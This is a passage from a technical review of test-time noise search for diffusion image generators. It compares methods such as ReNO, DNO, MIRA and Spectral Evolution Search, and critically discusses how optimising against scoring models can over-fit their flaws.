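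Beam search keeps several partial images at each resolution, completes each one in a few different ways, and continues from those whose completed images score best. With the aesthetic predictor and 390 images, it reached an aesthetic score of 7.75, well above random search's 7.19. CLIP score was 0.67 for both, and ImageReward was higher with beam search, at 0.95 compared with 0.87. A higher selection score therefore doesn't always mean larger losses on other metrics.

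None of these small scoring models helped much with spatial arrangement. On the spatial prompts of T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark, choosing the best of 195 images by ImageReward raised the score only from 0.26 to 0.27, while LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, raised it to 0.36. ImageReward's small gain agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that it does no better than guessing on spatial descriptions. Ma and colleagues found a larger gain with ImageReward on FLUX, from 0.24 to 0.32. Some of that gain may come from choosing images that simply contain both objects, since even the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, raised the score to 0.26.

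LLaVA-OneVision takes 500 milliseconds to score an image, 36 times as long as CLIP score. This adds about 2 per cent to the 23 seconds FLUX takes to generate an image, but more than 60 per cent to the 800 milliseconds Infinity-2B takes. With a one-step generator, scoring an image can take longer than generating it.

### When the search leaves ordinary noise behind

Random search uses only the kind of noise the generator saw in training. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) describes a search that can go beyond that kind. It uses a stochastic sampler and chooses the fresh noise that the sampler adds at every step. At each step, the search keeps a current noise, the pivot, and tries four candidates. Each candidate has a 40 per cent chance of being a new random draw, and is otherwise a variation on the pivot. The best candidate becomes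 the next pivot, and the search does this 20 times before the sampler moves on. As in search over paths, the scores come from one-step estimates of the clean image.

The search radius λ controls how large the variations can be. In Ramesh and Mardani's tests, values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best, and scores dropped sharply when λ was much larger. A rough calculation shows why. A noise array of d independent standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to √d. A variation moves it up to λ√(2d) in a random direction, and random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared lengths add up. If the step lengths are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, then after K steps

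$$\text{length} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}K\lambda^2}.$$

With K = 20, the final noise is 14 per cent too long at λ = 0.15, but almost four times too long at λ = 1. The generator never trained on noise that long, and its estimate of the clean image stops making sense. New random draws restart the walk, which may be why this search works better with a large λ than zero-order search does.

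A large λ also sometimes made both searches produce completely white images when the score was brightness, or a single flat colour when the score rewarded images that compress to small files. Ramesh and Mardani note that this happened only with scores that ignore the prompt, and write that it "could be construed as extreme efficacy of our method".

They have a point that the fault lies in the choice of score, because a white image does maximise brightness. But someone who typed "a black lizard" wanted a picture of one, and a method that can leave the generator's normal range lacks the protection of random search. The problem may not be limited to large λ. At the recommended setting, the average brightness of their 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet pictures rose from 0.50 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is pure white, so most of those pictures must have been nearly blank.

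With Stable Diffusion the effect was milder, and average brightness rose from 0.48 to 0.71. Ramesh and Mardani noticed that the search repeatedly blurred the picture, hid or shrank the subject, or turned a photograph into a cartoon. When the target was CLIP score, it exaggerated distinctive features, such as the red nose of a red wolf. Their main tables report only the score that the search was maximising, so they can't show how much of the improvement a different judge would confirm.

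Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, did use a separate judge. Their generator had not learned to draw particular ImageNet categories, so they steered it with a classifier's gradient and then picked the best of several results. Images made this way can score well with the guiding classifier without showing the right category, so the paper also tried using a second classifier to make the final choice. With eight candidates, a third-party classifier put 35.8 per cent of the chosen images in the right category when one classifier both steered and chose, and 49.2 per cent when a second classifier chose. Two classifiers with four candidates did slightly better than one with eight. The second classifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

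### A cheaper scorer instead of a cheaper image

A proxy can also make scoring faster. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) uses SANA-Sprint, a distilled model that makes an image in one step. To score its output with a language model, one usually runs all 20 layers of the generator, decodes the compressed result into pixels, encodes those pixels again with CLIP, and asks the language model whether the image matches the prompt.

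Verifier on Hidden States (VHS) stops the generator early and takes the internal activations from layer 7. A small network translates these into a form that a language model with half a billion parameters can process. The language model outputs yes or no, and its probability for that answer becomes the score. Only the winning candidate goes through the remaining layers and becomes a picture. Because it continues the same calculation, no second renderer can introduce a mismatch. The risk is that the activations contain too little information, or that the language model misinterprets them.

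Making and scoring one candidate took 102 milliseconds instead of 277, or 63 per cent less time. The saving for a whole search is smaller because the winning candidate still has to be finished. Choosing the best of six took 54 per cent less time (767 milliseconds against 1,662), and choosing the best of two took 34 per cent less.

Bucciarelli and colleagues compared the two scorers on GenEval, a benchmark that automatically checks objects, counts, colours and positions. SANA-Sprint scored 71.6 per cent without selection.

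| Time allowed | Usual scorer | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4 (best of 2) | 78.1 (best of 4) |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8 (best of 4) | 80.5 (best of 9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4 (best of 6) | 80.9 (best of 15) |

VHS does better under a time limit because it can evaluate more candidates. When both scorers evaluated four candidates, the usual scorer was slightly ahead, at 78.8 against 78.1. The advantage of VHS shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.5 as the time limit grows, because each extra candidate adds less.

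GenEval isn't an independent check on either scorer, because its evaluator produced the yes-or-no labels used to train both. The comparison between the two scorers is reasonably fair, but the gain over no selection might be smaller with an evaluator that wasn't used to train either.

The choice of layer matters a great deal. At 1,100 milliseconds, activations from layer 1 gave 71.3 per cent, no better than choosing at random, and those from layer 19 gave 76.5. Bucciarelli and colleagues think that the early layers are still too noisy and that the last ones mostly hold visual detail rather than meaning. Each new generator architecture also needs its own VHS scorer, but VHS kept its lead after the researchers fine-tuned SANA-Sprint on other images. On a second one-step generator, PixArt-α-DMD, it cut scoring time by 48 per cent and matched the usual scorer to within about 0.7 points.

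Similar shortcuts exist for generators that take many steps. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* describes a 2026 scoring model that rates noisy arrays directly and can combine several noise levels into a steadier score, though this takes more computation. For image editing, *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) checks whether a half-finished image is clear enough to rate before deciding whether to continue with it. Stopping earlier saves more time, but the rating is less accurate because the image is noisier.

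## Gradient search through one-step generators

Best-of-N and zero-order search use only each image's score. Most scoring models are neural networks, so a search can also compute the gradient of the score, which gives the effect of a small change in each number of the initial noise. It can then adjust all these numbers at once, in the direction that raises the score fastest.

To compute the gradient, the program works backwards from the score through the scoring model, the image decoder and the generator. With a 50-step sampler, it goes back through 50 network passes, which takes a lot of memory. It also multiplies 50 sets of derivatives together, so the gradient can become very large or shrink to almost nothing. A one-step distilled model has only one generator pass to go back through.

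*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient search through one-step and multi-step generators, with CLIP score as the target. DOODL, an earlier method, follows the gradient through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 2.1. It took 20 minutes per image, used 40 gigabytes of memory, and raised CLIP score by 0.03. ReNO, using SD-Turbo, a one-step model distilled from Stable Diffusion 2.1, took 10 seconds per image, used 10 gigabytes, and raised the score by 0.12.

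### ReNO

ReNO (Reward-based Noise Optimization) works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise and turn it into an image in one step.
2. Rate the image with four scoring models and add up the weighted scores.
3. Compute the gradient, cap its size, and move the noise along it.
4. Repeat 50 times and deliver the highest-scoring image found on the way.

The quantity it tries to raise is

$$J(z) = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i\big(F_{\text{one}}(z,c),\,c\big) + 0.01\,K(z), \qquad K(z) = (d-1)\log\lVert z\rVert - \tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

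where F_one is the one-step generator and d is the number of values in the noise array. K is the log-probability of the noise's length, up to a constant. It is highest at a length of √(d−1), which is 128 for SD-Turbo, and falls by roughly the square of any deviation. A noise 10 units too long therefore loses one point, as much as a full point on ImageReward.

Eyring and colleagues combined four scoring models so that the search would not overfit the faults of any one of them. With each score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ImageReward has a weight of 4, HPSv2 and CLIP score each have a weight of 1, and PickScore has a weight of 0.5. They tested the idea on SD-Turbo, using the colour, shape and texture prompts of T2I-CompBench. They did not use the aesthetic predictor in the optimisation.

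| Score optimised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 5.65 |
| CLIP score | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 5.71 |
| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 5.75 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 5.70 |

ImageReward alone produces nearly all of the improvement in matching the prompt. The other three reward models add little to that, but they turn a small drop in aesthetic quality into a small gain.

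Much of the improvement seems to be real. When Eyring and colleagues left one scoring model out of the optimisation, its score still rose for between 80 and 95 per cent of SD-Turbo's images, although PickScore and HPSv2 are built on the same kind of CLIP network, so each is a weak check on the other. Paid raters preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo in 77 per cent of comparisons, and to 50-step SDXL in more than 60 per cent. On an A100, ReNO took 20 seconds per image with SD-Turbo and 50 seconds with HyperSDXL, a larger one-step model.

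ImageSelect, a best-of-N method that uses no gradients, achieved 61 to 74 per cent of ReNO's gains on SD-Turbo. It raised the colour score to 0.72, the shape score to 0.56 and the texture score to 0.69.

ReNO delivers the same one-step image that the scoring models rated, so the proxy score equals the accurate score and there is no rendering error. The exception is FLUX-schnell, a fast distilled version of FLUX. Eyring and colleagues optimised its noise through one step, then made the final image from that noise in four steps. They report that the optimised noise carries over very well, and the GenEval result rose from 0.64 to 0.72. To measure any loss from switching to four steps, they would also have needed scores for the one-step images.

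### Why gradients find the scoring model's mistakes

Suppose the score rises linearly along one direction in noise space. A random noise sample's position along that direction follows a standard normal distribution, so the best of 200 samples reaches about 2.75 on average. A gradient search can move 10 units along it. The starting noise is nearly perpendicular to that direction, so the move increases the noise's length only from 128 to 128.4, which adds about 0.0015 points to ReNO's penalty.

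By contrast, shifting every noise by a distance s gives a KL divergence of s²/2 between the chosen noises and ordinary ones. For a shift of 10 units, this is 50, compared with 4.3 for best-of-200. The length penalty therefore gives little protection against this kind of drift. ReNO's good behaviour probably comes more from the mix of scoring models, the capped gradient and the early stop. Eyring and colleagues say that they do not want to find the true optimum, because it may be an image that exploits the scoring models.

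Direct noise optimisation (DNO) is a gradient method that works through a many-step sampler. Ye and colleagues ran it on SDXL with PickScore as the target and showed several images over 30 steps. Four started with scores between 21.81 and 23.46 and finished between 25.07 and 26.83. The best of 200 full renders averaged 23.77 in their main experiment, which used other prompts. As the scores climbed, unnatural patterns spread through the textures and the images broke down. One image's score peaked at 26.07 after 20 steps, then fell to 25.57. A few examples can't establish how often images break down this way, and Ye and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

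They blame high frequencies, the fine patterns that make up texture and grain. Low frequencies carry the layout and the large areas of colour. In their account, scoring models are too sensitive to fine patterns that people hardly notice, much as an image classifier can mistake one object for another after tiny changes to the pixels. Altering the grain is an easier way to raise the score than improving the composition, which requires coordinated changes to large parts of the picture. It also leaves the subject where it was.

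They also find that the generator damps high frequencies in the initial noise, which seems to count against this. In their theory, a pattern with frequency ω has an effect on the image proportional to ω^(−β/2), with β between 0 and 2. But there are far more fine patterns than coarse ones. Each doubling of frequency gives a band with four times as many patterns. If β is 1, each pattern has half the squared effect, so the band's total squared effect doubles. In a random draw, the contributions of all these patterns to the score mostly cancel out, whereas following the gradient adjusts them all to raise the score. DNO can also alter the fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds at later steps, when fine detail is forming.

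A gradient can mislead a search even if the scoring model is sound, because it describes only how the score changes near the current point. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) includes a toy problem in which gradient updates ended with a lower average score than no guidance. The updates moved the noise to nearby peaks that were lower than others further away.

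### Constraining the image

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that no limit on how far the noise moves can solve the problem, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a toy generator that multiplies its input by θ at each of T steps and adds fresh noise of variance σ². For two starting noises z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions of images is

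$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2.$$

A large enough θ can make this arbitrarily large, however close the two noises are. The proof shows that such generators can exist, but not how much real generators stretch the distance between noises.

MIRA therefore penalises change in the images. Its loss, which the search tries to lower, is

$$-R(x_0,c) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\lVert s(x_t\mid z_0,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert s(x_t\mid z,c)\rVert^2\Big).$$

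Here z₀ is the original noise, z is the optimised noise, x_t is the partly denoised image, and s is the generator's estimate of the direction in which that image becomes more probable. The sum is a substitute for the KL divergence between the distributions of images from the two noises, which is too hard to compute. The substitute is rough, since a true KL divergence is never negative and this sum can be. The comparison also fits stochastic samplers best, because a deterministic one-step model makes only one image from each noise and so gives no distributions to compare.

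Zhai and colleagues tested MIRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 animal prompts, running 50 iterations of 100 sampling steps each. They ran separate searches for each score, which has its own column below.

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic | PickScore | HPSv2 | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.04 | 5.37 | 20.39 | 0.278 | −0.12 |
| Best of 50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 21.37 | 0.321 | 0.11 |
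| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 25.57 | 0.287 | 0.95 |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 21.16 | 0.285 | 0.81 |

DNO's aesthetic score of 9.04 is a clear case of over-optimisation. The language model GPT-4o chose DNO's images over the unoptimised ones only 42 per cent of the time, and 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80 per cent of comparisons. The over-optimisation occurred even though DNO penalised unusual noise in these tests.

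MIRA avoids the damage, but for the three preference scores it does so largely by optimising less. It finished below best-of-50 on all three and took three times as long. When Zhai and colleagues gave both methods the same running time, GPT-4o chose MIRA's image for 24 of 45 prompts (53 per cent), which is no better than chance. They also told GPT-4o to mark down vivid colours and heavy sharpening, which should favour a method that stays close to ordinary images. A fairer test of the penalty would stop DNO when it reached MIRA's aesthetic score and then compare the images. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in language models acted much like stopping early, and MIRA's penalty may do the same.

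The brightness results are better evidence for MIRA. MIRA achieved 87 per cent of DNO's gain on brightness, far more than best-of-50 could, and its images still showed the animal.

On SDXL-Turbo, a one-step model, volunteers preferred MIRA to ReNO in 63 per cent of comparisons.

### A stricter constraint on the noise

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) constrains the noise much more tightly than ReNO does. Ordinary noise has a typical length, and its neighbouring values are unrelated. ReNO's penalty depends only on length, so it would stay the same if someone hid the letter A in a noise array without changing the array's length. Eyring and colleagues suspected that ReNO does add structure to the noise, and thought this might explain why its images were more varied than SD-Turbo's usual ones. Hwang and Sung regard such structure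 as the source of the problem.

Their test for structure uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites the array as a sum of waves. In ordinary noise, every frequency has about the same strength. They sort the wave coefficients y by frequency, divide them into blocks of 16, and require every block to satisfy

$$\sum_j |y_j| = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{2}\cdot 16 \approx 14.2, \qquad \sum_j |y_j|^2 = 16.$$

These are the average values for ordinary noise. FLUX's array has 65,536 numbers, so this gives 4,096 separate conditions, compared with one for a length penalty. Ordinary noise already comes close to meeting these conditions. In a million random arrays, the cosine similarity between an array and the nearest array that meets them all was never below 0.988.

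At each iteration, the method replaces the gradient with the nearest array that meets the conditions, updates the noise, and then corrects the noise in the same way. Correcting the gradient spreads its strength over all frequencies, when it may otherwise be concentrated in a few. The correction has an exact formula and takes 0.04 per cent of the running time.

The table shows results for one-step FLUX-schnell, optimised for the aesthetic predictor's score on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The optimisation did not use HPSv2 or ImageReward. MPGR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, penalises uneven frequencies but still allows them.

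| Method | Seconds per image | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | – | 5.99 | 0.296 | 0.83 |
| Gradient without a constraint, 200 iterations | – | 7.01 | 0.268 | 0.41 |
| MPGR, 200 iterations | 236 | 7.13 | 0.292 | 0.75 |
| Preconditioning, 60 iterations | 70 | 7.12 | – | – |
| Preconditioning, 200 iterations | 232 | 8.91 | 0.299 | 0.85 |

Without a constraint, the gradient search raised the aesthetic score by one point but halved ImageReward. With preconditioning, it raised the aesthetic score by almost three points without lowering the other scores. Optimising the aesthetic score alone with ReNO's length penalty reached 7.06 in 232 seconds, while best-of-200 reached 6.65.

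An experiment with the block size supports this explanation. When Hwang and Sung put all the coefficients in one block, which fixes only the overall totals, the aesthetic score reached 7.88 and HPSv2 fell to 0.262. Both scores were higher with blocks of 16. So MIRA's evidence against noise constraints applies to the loose constraints that Zhai and colleagues tested, and a tight one can work much better. But Hwang and Sung did not compare their method with MIRA.

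It is less clear that people would find the images three points better. The held-out scores stayed level, and they come from scoring models that may share some of the aesthetic predictor's weaknesses. With PickScore as the target, on 1,000 prompts, HPSv2 did rise from 0.286 to 0.315, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.71 to 5.62. The optimised images also differed as a group from the unoptimised ones, with an FID of 26.8 between the two sets, compared with 14.5 between two unoptimised sets. Hwang and Sung see this as a sign of improvement, but a fault shared by the optimised images could also raise the FID.

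The size of the gain is a reason for caution. Judging by the best-of-200 result, the scores of random noises have a standard deviation of about 0.24 aesthetic points, so 8.91 is about 12 standard deviations above the average. If the scores are even roughly normally distributed, no realistic number of random draws would reach it. The constraints make the optimised noise look ordinary at every frequency, but rank agreement measured on random noises would still be weak evidence of how it would perform with a slower teacher.

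### Learning the change once

All these methods start again for every image. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, train a second network, f, to make the change to the noise in a single pass. The one-step generator g stays as it is, and training lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac12\lVert f(z)\rVert^2 - R\big(g(z+f(z))\big)\Big].$$

The network f is a copy of the generator with a small set of added weights, and training changes only these weights. Training requires only random noise, prompts and a scoring model, with no example images.

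The first term approximates the KL divergence between the adjusted noises and ordinary ones. It would penalise the 10-unit shift by 50 points, compared with 0.0015 under ReNO's penalty. The exact KL has a further term, which is small if f changes slowly with z. If the change in f is never more than L times the change in z, that term is at most d(−log(1−L) − L). For SD-Turbo, where d is 16,384, this bound is 0.8 when L is 0.01 but 88 when L is 0.1, so it guarantees a close approximation only if f changes very slowly with z.

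Eyring and colleagues then use the data processing inequality. If two noise distributions go through the same generator, the KL divergence between the resulting image distributions cannot exceed the divergence between the noise distributions. Keeping the noise distribution close to the ordinary one therefore keeps the image distribution close as well. This doesn't contradict MIRA's claim, because Zhai and colleagues measure the distance between two individual noises, which guarantees nothing about the images. KL divergence compares whole distributions, and it can be large even when every noise has moved only a short way. The guarantee is useful only while the KL divergence stays small, and it doesn't make the scoring model more accurate.

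Making an image takes one pass through f and one through g. A full ReNO iteration on SD-Turbo, including scoring and the gradient, takes 0.4 seconds on an A100, so the two passes alone should take well under a second, compared with 20 seconds for ReNO. Eyring and colleagues report that the method recovers a substantial part of the gain from optimising each image separately. Hwang and Sung put training at tens of GPU-hours, and it has to be repeated for each new scoring target. If training takes 30 hours and saves 20 seconds an image, the time saved matches the training time after about 5,400 images.

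## Spectral Evolution Search: ranking candidates with 4-step and 10-step images

Most of the gradient searches deliver the same image that the scoring models rated, so they have little or no rendering error. Ye and colleagues proposed Spectral Evolution Search (SES) in February 2026. It can save time by scoring rough images and rendering only the last one in full. They argue that this works because of "ranking consistency", meaning that scoring rough images ranks the noises in much the same order as scoring full renders. SES needs no gradients, so it can use any scorer that returns a number, including a language model that grades images from the point of view of a photographer or a designer.

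### The algorithm

SES searches over only the coarse part of the initial noise. It separates this part with the Haar wavelet transform, which takes each two-by-two block of neighbouring numbers a, b, c and d and replaces it with one coarse number and three differences. The coarse number is

$$\frac{a+b+c+d}{2}.$$

Dividing by 2 instead of 4 keeps the variance of each coarse number at 1, so the coarse numbers have the same distribution as ordinary noise. SES then repeats the transform on the coarse numbers until it has applied it four times in total. Each remaining coarse number describes a block of 16 by 16 original numbers. For a 1024 by 1024 image from SDXL, this leaves 256 coarse numbers out of 65,536 numbers in total, each affecting an area of roughly 128 by 128 pixels. The transform is reversible, so SES can rebuild the full noise.

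The search itself uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a probability distribution to the best candidates found so far:

1. Draw one random noise, split it, and freeze the detail numbers for the whole search.
2. Give each coarse number a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Draw 10 sets of coarse numbers, combine each with the frozen detail, and render and score the results.
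4. Put these 10 together with the candidates kept from earlier rounds, and keep the best five.
5. Set the mean and variance of each coarse number to those of the five.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, which takes 20 rounds for 200 candidates.
7. Draw one more set from the final distribution, and render and deliver that image.

SES ignores correlations between the coarse numbers because five candidates are far too few to estimate them. The full formula also mixes in the previous distribution, with a default weight of only 0.00001.

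The search delivers a new draw from its final distribution, which it has never scored. This is reasonable if that distribution is narrow and centred on good noises. Ye and colleagues show that the variance shrinks as the search proceeds, and they interpret this as a shift from exploring to refining. But the variance would also shrink if the scores were meaningless. The variance of five random draws around their own mean is, on average, only four-fifths of the variance of the distribution they came from, so refitting to five new draws tends to narrow the distribution whether or not those draws are good.

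### Why search the coarse part?

The theory behind SES asks how a small change to the noise affects the image at each spatial frequency, from broad shapes (low) to fine detail (high). During denoising, the array is a mixture

$$\mathbf{x} = \alpha\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{image}} + \sigma\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{noise}},$$

where α rises from 0 to 1 and σ falls from 1 to 0. Let P(ω) be the average power of clean images at frequency ω. Noise has a power of 1 at every frequency.

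The derivation assumes that the change is small enough for its effects to be proportional to its size. It also assumes that the network treats each frequency separately and makes the best possible linear estimate of the clean image at each one, and that image power follows a power law, with P(ω) proportional to ω^(−β).

The share of the power that comes from the image is then

$$W = \frac{\alpha^2 P}{\alpha^2 P + \sigma^2},$$

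and a change ξ at that frequency grows or shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\xi}\frac{d\xi}{dt} = (1-W)\,\frac{\dot\sigma}{\sigma} + W\,\frac{\dot\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where the dots mean rates of change over time. While noise dominates, W is near 0 and the change shrinks along with σ. Once the image dominates, the change grows along with α. Low frequencies have more image power, so they reach the second stage earlier and lose less on the way.

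Ye and colleagues solve this approximately by treating W as a switch that jumps from 0 to 1. An exact solution gives the same answer. The right-hand side is half the rate of change of the logarithm of α²P + σ², and that quantity goes from 1 at the start to P at the end. The total gain is therefore

$$G(\omega) = \sqrt{P(\omega)} \propto \omega^{-\beta/2}.$$

Ye and colleagues measured β at about 1.29 in the compressed arrays that SDXL uses. At that value, a pattern with a sixteenth of another's frequency has about six times the effect on the image. *SeaCache* (2026), which describes a caching method for diffusion models, uses the same power law and derives the same kind of frequency filter, with β set to 2 for images. So the assumptions are not unusual, but two papers sharing them doesn't test whether real generators follow the formula.

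Fine patterns still matter collectively under this formula because there are so many of them. With β at 1.29, the 256 coarse numbers, which make up 0.4 per cent of the noise, account for about 14 per cent of the total squared effect on the image. Their average squared effect is about 36 times that of the whole array, but most of the variation between images still comes from the part that SES freezes. The formula also describes changes to the compressed image, and some of these may affect a scoring model's output much more than others.

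Ye and colleagues tested the choice on SDXL with the aesthetic predictor as the target. The first two rows below come from their main experiment and the rest from a separate set of tests, all with 200 candidates.

| Search method | Part of the noise searched | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 5.22 |
| Best-of-200 | All | 6.35 |
| Random search | Coarse | 6.28 |
| Cross-entropy | Coarse (SES) | 6.49 |
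| Cross-entropy | Detail | 5.84 |
| Cross-entropy | All | 5.96 |
| Cross-entropy | Random subspace the size of the coarse part | 5.66 |

Searching only the high frequencies achieved about half of SES's gain, so they clearly have some influence. Limiting random search to the coarse numbers did not help, since best-of-200 over the whole noise scored slightly higher. SES's advantage comes from combining the coarse numbers with the cross-entropy method. The five candidates this method keeps guide a search over 256 numbers much better than one over 65,536. Results were worse with two wavelet levels (6.38), which leave 4,096 numbers to search, and with six (6.29), which leave 16.

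### Results with full renders

In the main experiments, every method had 200 candidates, each scored as a full 50-step image, so the scores have no rendering error. Each column below shows a separate search that optimised that column's score.

| Model and method | CLIP score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no search | 32.07 | 21.16 | 27.34 | −0.14 | 5.22 |
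| SDXL, best-of-200 | 43.30 | 23.77 | 30.86 | 1.54 | 6.35 |
| SDXL, SES | 43.53 | 23.97 | 31.45 | 1.62 | 6.55 |
| FLUX.1-dev, no search | 33.26 | 22.00 | 28.08 | 1.02 | 6.19 |
| FLUX.1-dev, best-of-200 | 39.50 | 23.17 | 30.10 | 1.67 | 6.80 |
| FLUX.1-dev, SES | 40.18 | 23.35 | 30.68 | 1.79 | 7.03 |

SES came first in every column, but best-of-200 achieved most of the same gain. SES's gains over no search were 2 to 18 per cent larger than best-of-200's on SDXL and 11 to 38 per cent larger on FLUX. Zero-order search and search over paths did worse than best-of-200 on every score.

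Random search needs many more candidates to make a small improvement, because the best-of-N score rises so slowly with N. Under the normal selection model, SES's aesthetic score on SDXL is about the score expected from the best of 1,000 random noises. Matching SES's score on FLUX would take several thousand noises. When Ye and colleagues raised the budget to 1,000 candidates on SDXL, SES was still improving at the end, while best-of-N had flattened out soon after 200.

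On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SES reached an aesthetic score of 6.11, below the 6.19 of a method that repeatedly copies the most promising half-finished images. SES did improve versions of SDXL that other researchers had already trained on human preferences, raising the aesthetic score of one from 5.59 to 6.40.

### The proxies and the time they save

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the proxy is a latent consistency model that makes an image in four steps. For the flow-matching models FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, Ye and colleagues keep the original network and shorten the ODE solve from 50 steps to 10, 20 or 30. They argue that flow-matching models follow nearly straight paths, so larger steps should introduce little error.

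Counting the steps for 200 candidates and one final 50-step render gives the following savings:

| Renderer used for scoring | Steps for candidates | Total with final image | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 10,000 | 10,050 | – |
| 30 steps | 6,000 | 6,050 | 40% |
| 20 steps | 4,000 | 4,050 | 60% |
| 10 steps | 2,000 | 2,050 | 80% |
| 4-step distilled model | 800 | 850 | 92% |

On SDXL, Ye and colleagues report that the distilled model cut execution time by about 85 per cent, less than the 92 per cent expected from the step count. Much of the difference probably comes from decoding every candidate into pixels and scoring it, which takes the same time however few steps the renderer uses.

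Kim and Lee saw the same effect. When they added 64 one-step images to eight full SDXL renders, the step count rose by 16 per cent but the render time rose by about 49 per cent, because each extra image also needed decoding and text encoding. A one-step image therefore took as long as about three sampling steps, and a four-step image should take as long as about six. Generating 200 four-step images and one full render would then take about 88 per cent less time than 200 full renders, which is close to the reported saving. This is only a rough check because the hardware and settings differed. It also suggests that replacing the four-step model with a one-step model would save much less time than the reduction in steps implies.

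Even with the 85 per cent saving, the search takes as long as about 30 full renders, which is enough time for best-of-30 with accurate scores. Under the normal model, best-of-30 gains 2.04 standard deviations on average, while best-of-200 with proxy scores gains 2.75 times the correlation r. The proxy search therefore does better only if r is above about 0.74. With the 10-step renderer, the search takes as long as about 41 full renders, and r would have to be above 0.79. SES achieves a larger gain from 200 accurate scores than best-of-200 does, so it may need a somewhat lower correlation, but the proxy still has to rank the noises fairly well.

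The problem does not arise when the final image is generated with the same few steps as the candidates. DiffSynth-Studio's *Inference Optimization Techniques*, a tutorial for the released SES code, uses FLUX.2-klein-4B with four steps for both, so the scoring model rates images made in the same way as the final one. The tutorial is a good demonstration of the search, but it provides no evidence about whether four-step scores predict 50-step scores.

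### Do rough images rank the noises correctly?

SES may tolerate a less accurate proxy than other searches do. Its candidates share the same fine noise and differ only in their coarse noise. Layout and large areas of colour appear early in denoising, so a 10-step render may preserve the differences between candidates even if it gets the texture wrong. But scores also depend on details such as badly drawn hands, and changing the coarse noise can alter those too.

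Ye and colleagues use final scores and example images to support their claim of ranking consistency. They report no rank correlation between proxy and accurate scores, although they could have computed one by rendering the same few dozen noises both ways.

On SDXL, SES beat its competitors when all of them used the same four-step proxy. This is a fair comparison of the search methods, but it doesn't rule out that the proxy removed a large part of every method's gain.

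On FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, the SES paper compares SES at 10, 20 or 30 steps with best-of-N, zero-order search and search over paths, all at 50 steps. It reports that the first point on the 10-step SES curve was already above every competitor's result with the full budget. This is a practical success, since each 10-step candidate took a fifth of the steps. But the comparison changes both the search method and the number of steps, and SES was already the better method when all the methods used 50 steps.

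In the earlier FLUX results, which used full renders, SES's lead over best-of-200 ranged from 10 per cent of SES's own gain (for CLIP score) to 27 per cent (for the aesthetic predictor). A proxy could lose nearly that much of the gain and still leave SES ahead. The 10-step result therefore suggests that 10-step scoring keeps most of SES's gain on FLUX, but it doesn't show how much is lost. To measure the loss, Ye and colleagues would need to run SES twice from the same starting noise, once with 10-step scores and once with 50-step scores, and compare the accurate scores of the final images. Repeating this over many prompts would average out the luck of individual searches.

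The example images show proxy-guided results next to results guided by full renders. Ye and colleagues point to the similar layouts and say the differences are mostly in the details. But similar images are weak evidence that the proxy ranks candidates correctly. Two SES runs that start from the same reference noise share the 99.6 per cent of it that SES freezes, so their images may look alike even when poor scores guide one of them. A rough image can also closely resemble its finished version while the scores still put two similar candidates in the wrong order.

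In another experiment with different samplers, SES reached an aesthetic score of 6.27 with a 20-step sampler and between 6.40 and 6.49 with five 50-step samplers. SES used the same sampler for the search and the final image, so the result shows that SES can improve 20-step images, but not that 20-step scores predict the scores of 50-step images.

One of the 50-step samplers still reached 6.40 despite adding fresh random noise at every step. Ye and colleagues conclude that the coarse structure SES finds can survive random disturbances. Switching from a four-step model to a 50-step one is different, because it can change every image in the same direction.

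Direct measurements give reason to doubt these rankings, at least for distilled models. Kim and Lee used other distilled models as proxies and found a rank agreement of at most 0.12 for three learned scoring models.

### Does averaging the kept candidates remove proxy error?

Ye and colleagues also argue that SES tolerates errors in the proxy scores because it learns from a group of candidates. If one of the five is selected by mistake, the other four dilute its effect. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

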